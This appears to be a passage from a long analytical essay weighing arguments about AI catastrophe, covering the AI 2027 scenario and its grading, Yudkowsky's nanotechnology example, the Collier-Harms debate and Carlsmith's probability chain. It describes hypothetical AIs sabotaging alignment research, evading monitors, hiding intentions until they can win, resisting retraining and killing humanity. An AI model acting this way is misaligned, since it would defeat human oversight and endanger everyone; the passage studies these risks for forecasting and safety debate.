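The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs do more and more of the work of AI research. China steals one of them. During 2027 the company finds signs that its newest AI is sabotaging alignment research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes to carry on, and by 2030 misaligned AIs run nearly everything and kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, it votes to slow down a little, and the company switches to safer methods, which work.

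Eli Lifland and his co-authors made a bolder claim for this story than Yudkowsky and Soares made for theirs. Their summary, which a forum user called Manuel reposted with permission, describes the scenario as "our best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety, Lifland explained that they tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as the timing, the misalignment and the role of government. Then they filled in details they knew were improbable. For example, the particular goals they gave the AI had perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right.

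Lifland also pointed out a problem with writing down the most likely event at every step. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month. A story that always picks the most likely outcome for the month will never include it. But over three years the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97^36, or about 67 percent. A realistic story therefore has to contain some unlikely events, and critics will complain about each of them. Lifland thinks the scenario probably included too few.

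According to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI 2027 team saw 2027 as roughly the most likely single year for human-level AI to arrive, but none of them was ever confident that it would arrive then. The median, the date by which each gave even odds of its arrival, was 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, and 2031 for Lifland. A median can fall well after the most likely year when there is a long tail of later possibilities. Several newspapers compared 2027 with the new medians, which made the authors' change of mind look larger than it was.

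*AI 2027* made numerical predictions, so people can grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

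At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, everything takes about 1.54 times as long (1/0.65). The scenario has superintelligence arriving at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would take about 49 months and arrive in the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then added another year because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent. This is higher than the earlier figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because they had removed some older predictions from the set, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been surprisingly slow. They judged that the whole "China Wakes Up" section had been wrong, since the Chinese government doesn't seem to have merged the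 country's AI projects. Their own forecasts have moved both ways. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI had slipped to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to 2035. In April both brought their forecasts for automated coding forward by about a year and a half, and in August the authors' timelines shortened slightly again.

The authors were assessing their own scenario, so a second assessment is useful. FutureSearch, which contributed a more cautious forecast to the original project, published *AI 2027 Update* in 2026. Its forecaster found an "unnerving number of parallels" with real events and moved the expected arrival of superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. Some parallels are close, such as an AI that becomes a skilled hacker as a side effect of learning to write code. In a looser one, the scenario's OpenBrain sidelines or fires individual employees who sympathise with AI safety,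 while in reality the US defense secretary declared the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk and a federal judge blocked the decision. Anyone who looks for resemblances that loose will find some, and the forecaster admits having no way to measure how many details were right.

The slower pace provides very little direct evidence about the endpoint. The two endings share the same history up to the committee's vote, so every prediction graded so far belongs to both. Even if all of those predictions had come true to the day, we would have no reason to expect the ending in which people die rather than the one in which they live. The endings differ in how the committee votes and whether the safer methods work, and revenue and benchmark scores can't measure either. The authors also warned from the start that their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because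 the early part mostly extends existing trends.

Delay could still matter indirectly. A few months make the difference between the two endings, so an extra year or two should improve the odds if people use it well, although how much depends on whether takeoff is fast, which is disputed. A single figure for the average pace also hides some errors that matter more. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but in February the authors put the real lead at zero to two months. A smaller lead leaves a company less room to slow down, which makes the good ending harder to reach. The Chinese government's apparent lack of urgency makes it easier to reach, because fear of China is a large part of what drives the race.

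Lifland's views on the endpoint rest on other grounds. On AXRP, Lifland called the outcome overdetermined once everybody defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, and treated the biological weapon as one possible mechanism. But Lifland also put the chance that such AIs would kill all humans at under 50 percent, because keeping people alive would use so few of the AIs' resources. Lifland must therefore consider the loss of control overdetermined, not the deaths in the story.

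The authors also tried for some time to write a good ending that would hold up if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it needed too much cooperation between countries. This result is useful, but it mostly shows how their own assumptions fit together, since writers with a different view of international politics might have found such an ending.

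### Nanotechnology as a lower bound

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. He claims that a sufficiently capable AI with even a modest connection to the outside world could easily become overwhelmingly powerful without human infrastructure. His usual example is nanotechnology, which means building machines molecule by molecule. In his scenario, the AI gets unwitting people to make its first molecular machines, which then build better ones. Tiny robots he calls "diamondoid bacteria" spread through the atmosphere and kill everybody at the same moment. He calls this his "lower-bound model" and says that what we know about the physical limits of nanotechnology is "sufficient to carry the point".

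We can't know the best plan a superintelligence would find, but it would be at least as good as any workable plan we can find ourselves. So if a plan that humans have already thought of would be enough to defeat us, the AI's best plan would be enough too. This argument is valid, but it depends on the human plan working. If that plan wouldn't work, the AI may still be capable of defeating us, but we would need another reason to think so. The best lower bound on what the AI could do is therefore the dullest plan that would be enough, since every impressive feature is one more thing that might turn out to be impossible.

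*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a physicist who simulates nanoscale materials and writes as titotal, examines the science behind diamondoid bacteria. Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase, but in the early 2000s a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration began trying to build things out of diamond-like carbon by pushing molecules into place. They hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Almost all of them worked on theory. In one of their simulations, a tool tried to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but four times out of five the atoms came away with the tool. In a later simulation the tool succeeded every time, but titotal found this hard to believe. The simulated tools also tended to react with each other and become useless.

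Only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. They gave up on diamond after ten months because they couldn't reliably image the surface, and so couldn't tell whether an atom had landed. Moriarty told titotal that we are "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. titotal guessed that nanofactories of this kind were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all, but stressed that the investigation covered one proposed method and was not a refutation of AI risk as a whole.

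Readers disagreed about whether any of this mattered. One reader, in the discussion under *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, objected that slow human progress is little evidence of what a superintelligence could do. The reader wanted any limit on such an AI to be argued from physics, for instance by showing that the necessary reactions take more energy than so small a machine could store. The objection seems right, and the weakest part of the critique is the figure of 60 years, because it assumes that research continues at the pace of 2023. The problem of tools sticking to each other is a better argument, since greater intelligence doesn't change how atoms bond, although a clever designer might find a way around it. *Grey goo is unlikely* similarly argues that controlling atoms so precisely requires something very much like an enzyme. If so, workable nanotechnology may look a lot more like ordinary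 biology than like tiny diamond robots.

Other readers replied that the example was unnecessary, because an AI could use conventional biotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable and the AIs in AI 2027 both do something like this. A biotechnology example requires less new science, and it supports the claim that an AI could kill a very large number of people.

A disease can't do everything that Yudkowsky used nanotechnology for. It can't run a power station, and an AI that killed the people who maintain its chips would soon stop working. AI 2027 avoids this problem by having its AIs direct the construction of robots and factories for about two years before they kill anyone. That plan needs no molecular machines, but everybody can see the factories going up, and people have to keep trusting the AIs throughout. One reader of titotal's post made much the same point, that easy nanotechnology is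 essential to the version of the story in which everyone dies without warning. If nanofactories are impossible, extinction remains possible, but we should be less sure that an AI could attack before it had either won our trust or built its own industry.

Nanotechnology also appears elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*. When Yudkowsky describes AIs so dangerous that we would get only one try at aligning them, his first two examples are AIs that could build a nanosystem, though he adds others that work by hacking or manipulating people. He also argues that the makers of a safe AI would have to use it for a very large task that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is using nanomachines to destroy the world's advanced chips. Replacing the nanomachines with a virus would not be enough to fix the argument, because he also uses them to indicate how powerful an AI would have to be before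 it could save us.

### When a story changes jobs

Sometimes an author uses a story for one purpose, runs into an objection and then says the story was for something else. The philosopher Colaço describes a similar mistake in science in *The Problem of Explaining Shifting Targets*. People wanted to know why eating turmeric prevents cancer. Researchers found that a chemical in turmeric acts against tumours in laboratory studies, and many people took this as the explanation. But food contains little of the chemical and the body absorbs it poorly, so the studies explain at most why it might work if it reached the tumour. Colaço thinks it is often good to change the question, but a mistake to do so without noticing and treat the answer as if it answered the original question. Two questions differ when there could be evidence for one that isn't evidence for the other.

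The same test works for stories about AI. Evidence that nanofactories are feasible would support a lower bound on what an AI could do, but it would do almost nothing to show that a story is a clear illustration. So an author who replies to titotal that the robots were only an illustration is, perhaps sincerely, answering a different question. The claim that an AI could easily overpower us without human infrastructure then has less support, and the author should either provide more or hold the claim less firmly.

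It's hard to say whether anyone switched here. In a single sentence, written more than a year before titotal's critique, Yudkowsky called nanotechnology a "concrete example" and said that its lower bounds established the point. According to one reader, he often says that the argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology. If that's his view, some other example has to establish the whole point, including the AI's independence from human infrastructure.

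A reader who suspects that an author has changed their account of a scenario's purpose in response to an objection can check what the author wrote before it. AI 2027 described its story as a best guess and put numbers next to it, so a later claim that it was only meant to start a conversation wouldn't be plausible. The reader can also check whether an author takes credit for a detail that comes true, as Zvi Mowshowitz did with parallel scaling, while saying that most of the details don't matter.

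Authors can also openly change what a forecast is about. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues said that their forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier supplementary material implied that they allowed for other causes of delay, such as government intervention, though they admit that they hadn't thought much about it and that some of them were assuming the opposite. The new forecasts are harder to prove wrong, because if AI arrives late, regulation might be the reason. Lifland and colleagues also edited the older material to match, so grading the original forecast requires a copy from before August 2026.

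## How much a flaw in one scenario should lower the estimate

Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30 percent, and a critic then shows that a well-known story about it can't be right. The reader should barely change the estimate in some cases and cut it by two thirds in others, depending on what else must be rejected along with the story. Simple probability can distinguish these cases. The numbers in these examples are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger.

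### Ruling out a single story

Let C be the catastrophe, and let S be one complete story, with all its details, that ends in C. Whenever S happens, C happens too. If we learn that S won't happen, we have to subtract its probability from the probability of C, and also from the total probability of everything that might still happen. So

P(C | not S) = (P(C) − P(S)) / (1 − P(S)).

If the probability of catastrophe, P(C), is 0.30 and the probability of the story, P(S), is 0.001, ruling out the story lowers the estimate to 0.299 / 0.999, or about 0.2993. One in a thousand is a reasonable figure for a detailed story. A story with thirty turning points, each with a four-in-five chance of going as written, has about a one in 800 chance of happening.

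So if a critic has refuted only the story, its author is right to reply that it was just an example. By the same arithmetic, an author who persuades us that the story is twice as likely as we thought raises our estimate of the danger by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

The result changes if S is a broad type of story. Suppose a reader thinks a third of the danger comes from futures in which an AI copies itself out of the company that made it. P(S) is then 0.10, and a proof that no AI could do this would lower the estimate to 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22. This is a larger drop than an objection to the fictional company's choice of chips would cause, because the proof rules out every story that involves an escape rather than just one story.

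### Assumptions that many stories share

Call such an assumption A. The overall estimate is an average of the danger with A and the danger without it, weighted by how likely each is:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A).

Suppose A has a probability of 0.5, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 if A is true and 0.1 if it is false. The overall chance of catastrophe, P(C), is then 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. If a critic refutes A, the estimate falls to 0.10.

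Now suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.32 with A and 0.28 without it. The estimate again starts at 0.30, but refuting A lowers it only to 0.28. In general, refuting A lowers the estimate by P(A) × (P(C | A) − P(C | not A)). So refuting an assumption lowers the estimate a lot only if we thought the assumption was fairly likely and it greatly raised the chance of catastrophe.

Counting how many of the stories contain an assumption can be misleading about how much refuting it should lower the estimate. In the example with 0.32 and 0.28, A is true in more than half of the cases that end in catastrophe (0.16 out of 0.30), but refuting it lowers the estimate only from 0.30 to 0.28, because the futures without A are nearly as dangerous.

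Few objections refute an assumption completely. If a critic's argument only lowers P(A) from 0.5 to 0.25, the estimate in the first example falls to 0.20, not 0.10. Some correct objections should raise the estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares made their fictional company fairly careful, so if a critic showed that real companies are sloppier, the story would be wrong on that point but catastrophe would seem more likely.

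A commenter in the discussion of *The Problem*, an online statement of the case for extreme danger, roughly estimated how much an assumption of this kind matters. The commenter thought an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with AIs near human level before those AIs became obviously superintelligent. If someone agreed, thought the three years as likely as not, and put the overall danger at 0.30, they would have to put it at 0.45 without the extra time and 0.15 with it. Learning that progress will be gradual enough to allow those three years should therefore halve their estimate. This is a single commenter's guess, but it falls between my two invented cases, in which refuting the assumption removed either most of the danger or hardly any.

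### Mistakes as evidence about the author

A mistake that doesn't affect the ending can still be a reason to trust the author less. Suppose a reader relies on an author's general model of how AI will develop and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that it is sound. The chance of catastrophe is 0.45 if the model is sound and 0.075 if it isn't, so the overall estimate is 0.27 + 0.03, or 0.30 again. A critic then finds a flaw of a kind that is twice as likely to appear if the model is unsound. This halves the odds that the model is sound from 1.5:1 to 0.75:1, which is a probability of about 0.43. The new estimate is 0.43 × 0.45 + 0.57 × 0.075, or about 0.24.

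For many flaws, "twice as likely" is too high. A story might have ten independent turning points, where an author with a sound model gets each one right with probability 0.8 and an author with an unsound model does so with probability 0.6. The chance of at least one mistake is then 89 percent for the first author and 99 percent for the second, so learning that the story contains a mistake lowers the estimate only from 0.30 to 0.29. Five mistakes out of ten would be more than seven times as likely from the second author and would lower the estimate to about 0.14.

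It also matters whether the mistakes people make in the story all help it reach its ending. Kraus makes a similar complaint about the Sable story. In Kraus's reading, neither the company nor the hundreds of businesses that first adopt the AI test it seriously, intelligence agencies detect its cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and a plague goes on for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus thinks these point to a deeper gap in the book, which sometimes assumes that society will sleepwalk into superintelligence, even though job losses, deepfake scams and other disruptions could easily alarm people before then.

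The errors in the story all favour the AI, and one false belief about how people respond to danger would explain them. Inferring that belief from the errors is more reasonable than concluding that the argument is wrong because the story contains an error. Since a single belief would explain all the errors, we shouldn't count them as several independent reasons for doubt.

A reader who has independently worked through the causes of the danger has less reason to change their mind when the author makes a mistake. Even losing all trust in the author doesn't bring the estimate to zero, because the danger could still be real if the author's model is wrong. In the example, the estimate falls to 0.075.

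### The replacement test

We can test an objection to a scenario by replacing the criticised element with the most likely alternative and checking whether the scenario still ends in catastrophe. If it does, the flaw was in a local detail; otherwise, the critic has found something the argument needs. The test compares P(C | A) with P(C | not A), where C is catastrophe and A is the criticised element. The answer is usually a matter of degree, so catastrophe might, for example, remain possible but become half as likely.

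People can bias this test without meaning to. An author may substitute something that has the same effect under a different name, and a critic may substitute a stroke of luck that would prevent catastrophe in any scenario. The replacement should be something both of them find realistic. If the author then has to repair another part of the story, that repair makes the story less probable too.

We can try this on the officials who never suspect an AI. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes a variation from the book in which they do find out. The company alerts the government, people argue in a presidential office, and the cautious side perhaps wins, but foreign spies later steal a copy of the AI and more reckless operators run it. The story still ends in catastrophe, but that ending is less likely because it now requires a successful theft, a reckless thief and a government that hasn't made good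 use of the delay. How much less likely depends largely on what people could learn during the delay, which is also what Clara Collier and Max Harms disagree about.

### Does the argument need an intelligence explosion?

In an intelligence explosion, AIs become good at AI research and build smarter AIs, which are better still at it, and this repeats until the AIs far exceed all of humanity. An earlier version of Collier's review, which Harms quotes, called the explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows" in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Harms denied that most of the book's points need an explosion, and also argued that continuous progress can be quick, since AI 2027 forecasts an intelligence explosion by extending existing trends.

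Clara Collier replied in the comments under his post. She agreed that her wording was inaccurate, and said she had written several drafts that distinguished an intelligence explosion from a fast takeoff and a radical discontinuity before settling on the most extreme version. She still thought the book's argument needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with general human-level ability and the systems before it. Without one, she found the case "maybe plausible" but couldn't see how it could be certain. She said she would have agreed with a book that claimed only that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high.

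Collier's published review reflects part of this change. Collier writes about fast takeoff where the earlier version had an intelligence explosion, and criticizes the book's certainty. This objection is much narrower than the claim that everything in the book depends on the explosion.

Another commenter denied that the Sable story contains any such break. It includes three technical advances, all of which the commenter found plausible, and one could describe the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in much the same way, as access to tools, practice on a wide range of problems with scored answers, and training data written by other AIs. Earlier AIs in the story had also already thought about how to avoid retraining. Collier pointed instead to the moment when Sable starts thinking in something like a new language, which the company's monitors can't follow. She also objected to the book's talk of "deep"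 capabilities defeating "shallow" tricks, since calling abilities deep and safeguards shallow doesn't show that the safeguards would fail.

A third commenter conceded the point about the jump to Collier, then in effect applied the replacement test by suggesting three alternatives. An update might scramble the AI's reasoning without making it smarter, so that the monitors stop working. The company might loosen its safeguards as an experiment, and the AI might behave well enough that nobody tightens them again. Or the AI could develop a sense of humour that its monitoring program lacks, so the program misreads the AI's thoughts when they become sarcastic.

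I find these replacements convincing but incomplete. Monitoring can fail without a leap in intelligence, so the book didn't need that leap to explain why there is no warning. But an AI that evades monitoring and is no smarter than the previous model may not be able to do much harm. Someone still has to explain why the failure comes when it is fatal, and why nobody noticed a smaller failure of the same kind earlier.

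In his answer to Collier, Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove catastrophe is certain. He thought it may be easy to predict that a misaligned superintelligence would crush us, but it isn't easy to predict how good alignment research will be when someone builds the first one. That makes part of the book's conclusion a hard call, in the book's own sense of the term. Another participant thought this was too generous and called it a medium call, since research that makes AI more capable seems likely to outpace research that makes it safe.

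### Correcting mistakes as we go

Collier said she hadn't tried to defend gradual progress at length. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, of the AI company Mechanize, do so in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by using them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares say we can't do this with superintelligence because of a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals. After it, the AI would succeed if it tried, so the methods that keep it from trying must work the first time. Barnett and his co-authors ask why we should expect such a sharp line.

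They compare AI with genetic engineering for intelligence, which might eventually produce people who could easily defeat everybody else. But that would take many generations, and people could notice problems and adjust along the way. They also mention Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off but which couldn't take over the world either. They argue that AIs will pass through this middle range too, and that people will learn from how AIs behave there.

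The comparison with genetic engineering is weaker than it looks, because each generation of enhanced people would inherit most of its motives from ordinary people, which would give us decent grounds for expecting the last generation to resemble the ones we had already met. Barnett and his co-authors argue elsewhere in the piece that current AIs misbehave in recognisably human ways. That gives them a reason to extend the comparison to AI, but it rests on the AIs' values rather than on gradual progress. Microsoft's conduct under laws, courts and competitors is poor evidence of what it would do if no government could stop it.

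Their best evidence is that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, even though nobody had found a general solution to alignment. OpenAI released the models and patched the problems it saw. This is real progress, and it would be hard to explain if nothing we do to weak systems helps. But it is progress at fixing problems after they appear, and a record of preventing them would be more reassuring. In the discussion of *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a commenter pointed out that if a team notices and fixes problem A, then B, then C, we should become less confident that it will prevent problem D before it happens.

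### Only one try

In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the book describes the gap as the difference between failures we can learn from and failure that "kills the observer". Even if the transition from one to the other is gradual, our methods still have to work on both sides. The commenter was struck by how often people take this as a claim about sudden takeoff.

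The book's online notes, quoted in the same discussion, give an example. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You might first make him mock dictator of your town, to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so you learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. In the same way, an AI that can't win has a reason to behave well whatever it wants. Researchers could try to fool an AI into believing it has a chance to take over, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this relies on an untested theory of how its mind works and how it will change as the AI becomes more intelligent.

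Boaz Barak, who works on alignment, accepted the example but argued that there will be many generations of Bobs, each given a bigger job than the last, from intern to manager to mayor to governor of a province. For disaster to come as a surprise, every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thought we would more likely see increasingly large failures along the way. We might still ignore them, in which case we would have had "many shots and missed them all".

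How much a flaw in one scenario should lower the estimate depends a good deal on why a misaligned AI would wait. An AI that wants power for itself, and expects its makers to replace it next year, may prefer a poor chance now to none later. It would then try and fail, and people would get a warning. If it expects its successors to want the same things it does, it can leave the attempt to them. One participant asked Barak to suppose that all scheming AIs were perfectly allied. Barak doubted that an early model would acquire such a goal, identify with later models and wait for them to act.

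*Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes Sam Marks, who gave another reason to expect warnings, which is that AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it. I think this and Barak's argument make it likely that people will see some serious failures first. But catching clumsy attempts doesn't show that we would catch a competent one, and if people train an AI every time they catch it scheming, it may learn either to stop scheming or to avoid getting caught.

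The disagreement is then about how well good behaviour carries over to new situations. In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an imaginary pessimist tells an optimist that it doesn't matter whether the transition takes a day or a decade. The optimist agrees that the risk is real but asks why it should be high, since people build machines on land that work on aeroplanes and in submarines. The pessimist answers that perhaps two dozen things will change at once, and nobody gets two dozen solutions right the first time.

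If the 24 solutions were independent and each had a 95 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work would be only about 29 percent. But the optimist doubts that they are independent. An image generator has to learn to draw hands, birds and pleasing colours, and someone could have multiplied the chances of learning each one to argue that no such program would ever work. In fact, one general ability covered most of them. Whether a well-trained AI has a similar general ability to behave well is an open question, and multiplying the probabilities doesn't settle it.

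### Speed and the point of no return

Fast takeoff is a claim about how quickly AI improves. The existence of a point of no return is a claim about what people can undo. Either could be true without the other:

| | An AI failure can become irreversible | People can always reverse an AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| **AI goes from weak to superhuman in weeks** | People meet a system that could defeat them after almost no practice on similar ones | A brilliant system appears suddenly, but it still depends on people who can switch it off |
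| **AI goes from weak to superhuman over decades** | People practise for years on weaker systems but can't safely test their methods on one that could win | People make AI safer the way they made cars safer, accident by accident |

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. This definition does not depend on speed. Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar position on the book's website, in *What if AI is developed only slowly, and it slowly integrates with society?* They place the point of no return where some collection of AIs could take the planet's resources for itself, whether dangerous AI arrives in six months or after a long stall.

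We can apply the replacement test to each claim, such as the claim that takeoff will be fast. If takeoff is slow instead, takeover remains possible but is less likely, because people get more time, more examples and perhaps the help of AIs that are nearly as capable. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who describes a chain in which humans align a fairly capable AI, then humans and that AI align a better one, and so on. The chain might break, but it gives people a better chance than facing a superintelligence straight away.

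If instead people could reverse every AI failure, however late they noticed it, humanity couldn't permanently lose control. So the argument needs a point of no return. That is a modest assumption, because any path to permanent loss of control has a last moment at which people could still have turned back. Barnett and his co-authors effectively accept this when they grant that enhanced humans could eventually defeat everyone else with ease, though they dispute how abruptly we would reach that point.

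Collier argues that no particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success also depends on how people and other AIs respond, and on slow work such as biological experiments. An AI could exceed human experts for a long time and still be unable to take over. If she is right, people can move the point of no return by guarding laboratories or building better defences, and it may not be obvious when AIs have passed it.

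Gradual progress can also feel sudden when it crosses a threshold. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* gives the example of chess programs, which improved by about 50 rating points a year for four decades. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90 percent. At that rate of improvement, the standard rating formula gives a somewhat longer period of about 15 years, because lowering a player's expected score from 90 percent to 10 percent takes a change of about 760 rating points.

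Either way, the change isn't sudden for anyone paying attention. At 500 points a year, though, the same change would take about 18 months. Speed therefore determines how long people spend near the threshold, when some AI failures are serious enough to teach us something but not yet fatal, though it doesn't determine whether AIs cross it. This advantage of slow progress is missing from the reply that a decade is no better than a day.

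A point of no return doesn't by itself make disaster likely, since people might reach it with AIs that have no wish to harm them. Carlsmith notes that humans sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar conditions where less is at stake. To conclude that catastrophe is nearly certain, Yudkowsky and Soares must also claim that what people learn beforehand won't be enough. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom MacAskill quotes, accuses Yudkowsky of often conflating the two claims. Christiano agrees that we have to get the critical try right, but thinks we can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

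A sudden jump in ability would support the further claim, because the new system would be so unlike anything people had studied. But Bob's case supports it too, and Bob is no cleverer as a real dictator than he was as a mock one. He can just get away with more. So Collier is wrong if she means that the danger requires a jump in AI's abilities, but she is right that the argument doesn't show the danger to be certain.

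The commenter who thought three years of near-human AI would cut the danger to a third illustrates the difference. My figures for the danger are 0.45 without those years and 0.15 with them. So if AIs do eventually cross the threshold, people's methods would have a 55 percent chance of holding up without the three years and an 85 percent chance with them. Someone could believe that and be very frightened, but to believe the book's title, they would have to think the chance was close to zero with or without the three years.

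## Adding up routes to disaster and conditions for survival

Both AI catastrophe and survival could come about in several ways, so an overall estimate has to combine many separate guesses. In a disjunctive argument, an outcome is likely because any one of several routes would be enough to cause it. In a conjunctive argument, the conclusion follows only if several claims are all true.

The same facts can usually support either form. A burglar can get into a house if the door, the window or the skylight is open, so the owner is safe only if all three are shut. Likewise, if surviving AI requires X, Y and Z, disaster follows when any of them is missing. If disaster requires A, B and C, we survive as long as one of them doesn't happen. Anyone can therefore turn a conjunctive argument for disaster into a disjunctive argument for survival without changing their beliefs, so calling an argument disjunctive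 is not by itself a reason to be more afraid.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* quotes Jack Rabuck, who listened to a four-hour interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky and noticed that the interviewer thought many things all had to happen for humans to go extinct, while Yudkowsky thought many things all had to happen for humans to survive. MIRI sides with Yudkowsky, and argues in the same way that AI able to do science will overtake human scientists. It might do so because it is faster, because it is better at mathematics or because it can run on more hardware. MIRI thinks any one of these would be enough, so AI could stay near the human level for years only if none of them worked. This argument is fair if each advantage is enough on its own. A sceptic could doubt that about speed, for instance, since a fast thinker still has to wait for slow experiments.

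### Six things that must go wrong

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument for disaster as a chain of six premises and estimates how likely each one is if all the earlier ones are true. The third column shows the running product of these estimates.

| What has to be true by 2070 | Chance, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 65% |
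| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build a version that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
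| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a single AI taking over the world. He warned that his numbers were unstable. Using low and high guesses for every premise, he got results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and by May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10 percent. A reader who is now sure of the first two premises and accepts his figures for the other four would also get about 10 percent.

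In an appendix, Carlsmith restated the argument as six ways for things to go well, giving each a probability that assumes the ones before it have failed. The probabilities are 35, 20, 60, 35, 60 and 5 percent, which combine to about a 95 percent chance that things go well. Only the form of the argument has changed, but this version makes it easier to see where his optimism comes from. Of those 95 points, 35 come from the possibility that nobody can build such systems by 2070, and another 31 from the possibility that building safe ones isn't much harder than building unsafe ones. The other four ways contribute less than 30 points between them.

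Carlsmith also points out that the product is a lower bound, because it leaves out some routes to disaster. An AI could seize power after being deployed by accident, or after somebody built it out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He thought such cases added perhaps a percentage point or two. But if he has missed a likely one, the true danger could be well above 5 percent even if every number in the table is right.

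### Many things that must go right

Nate Soares lists the conditions for survival rather than the conditions for disaster. In 2022 he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent. When people kept asking how he could be so sure that humanity would hit such a narrow target, he answered that survival was the narrow target. He argued that many things still need to go right, including technical work on alignment, the behavior of the teams building AI, and coordination between countries. He allowed that these can partly substitute for each other, since a good enough technical solution might work even if countries don't cooperate.

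In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares criticises the report and Carlsmith replies. Soares objected that turning six premises for disaster into six ways of surviving doesn't correct for any bias, because the calculation is the same. He wanted to see survival also written as a chain of conditions that must all hold. In his example, which used numbers that weren't his own, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50 percent), a fairly easy alignment problem (75 percent) and a competent research culture (60 percent), which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. So someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain can arrive at a 5 percent or a 77 percent chance of disaster, depending on which outcome they write as the chain.

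Carlsmith found the example helpful but denied that humanity needs all three. We might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve the problem if it is easy. If people have even a 20 percent chance of surviving when at least one of the three is missing, the overall chance of survival rises from 22.5 percent to 38 percent.

Carlsmith thinks that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness" that a good formulation captures. If someone predicts that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should treat that as several separate unlikely events. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive by nature and others disjunctive, but he thought Carlsmith had put survival in the wrong group.

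Both lists mix alternatives with joint requirements. One of Carlsmith's ways to survive is that safe AI turns out not to be much harder to build than dangerous AI, but this only saves us if the people in charge also choose the safe kind and keep others from building the dangerous one. One of Soares's conditions might hold for any of several reasons. So when two people disagree about whether AI risk is "disjunctive", it helps to ask what they think would happen if one particular thing went wrong. Carlsmith and Soares gave different answers when they discussed what people would do after an AI caused a trillion dollars of damage but hadn't won. Carlsmith thought a catastrophe that killed 50 million people could lead to bans and intense cooperation between countries. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but doubted that any AI would be strong enough to do that much harm and too weak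 to win.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

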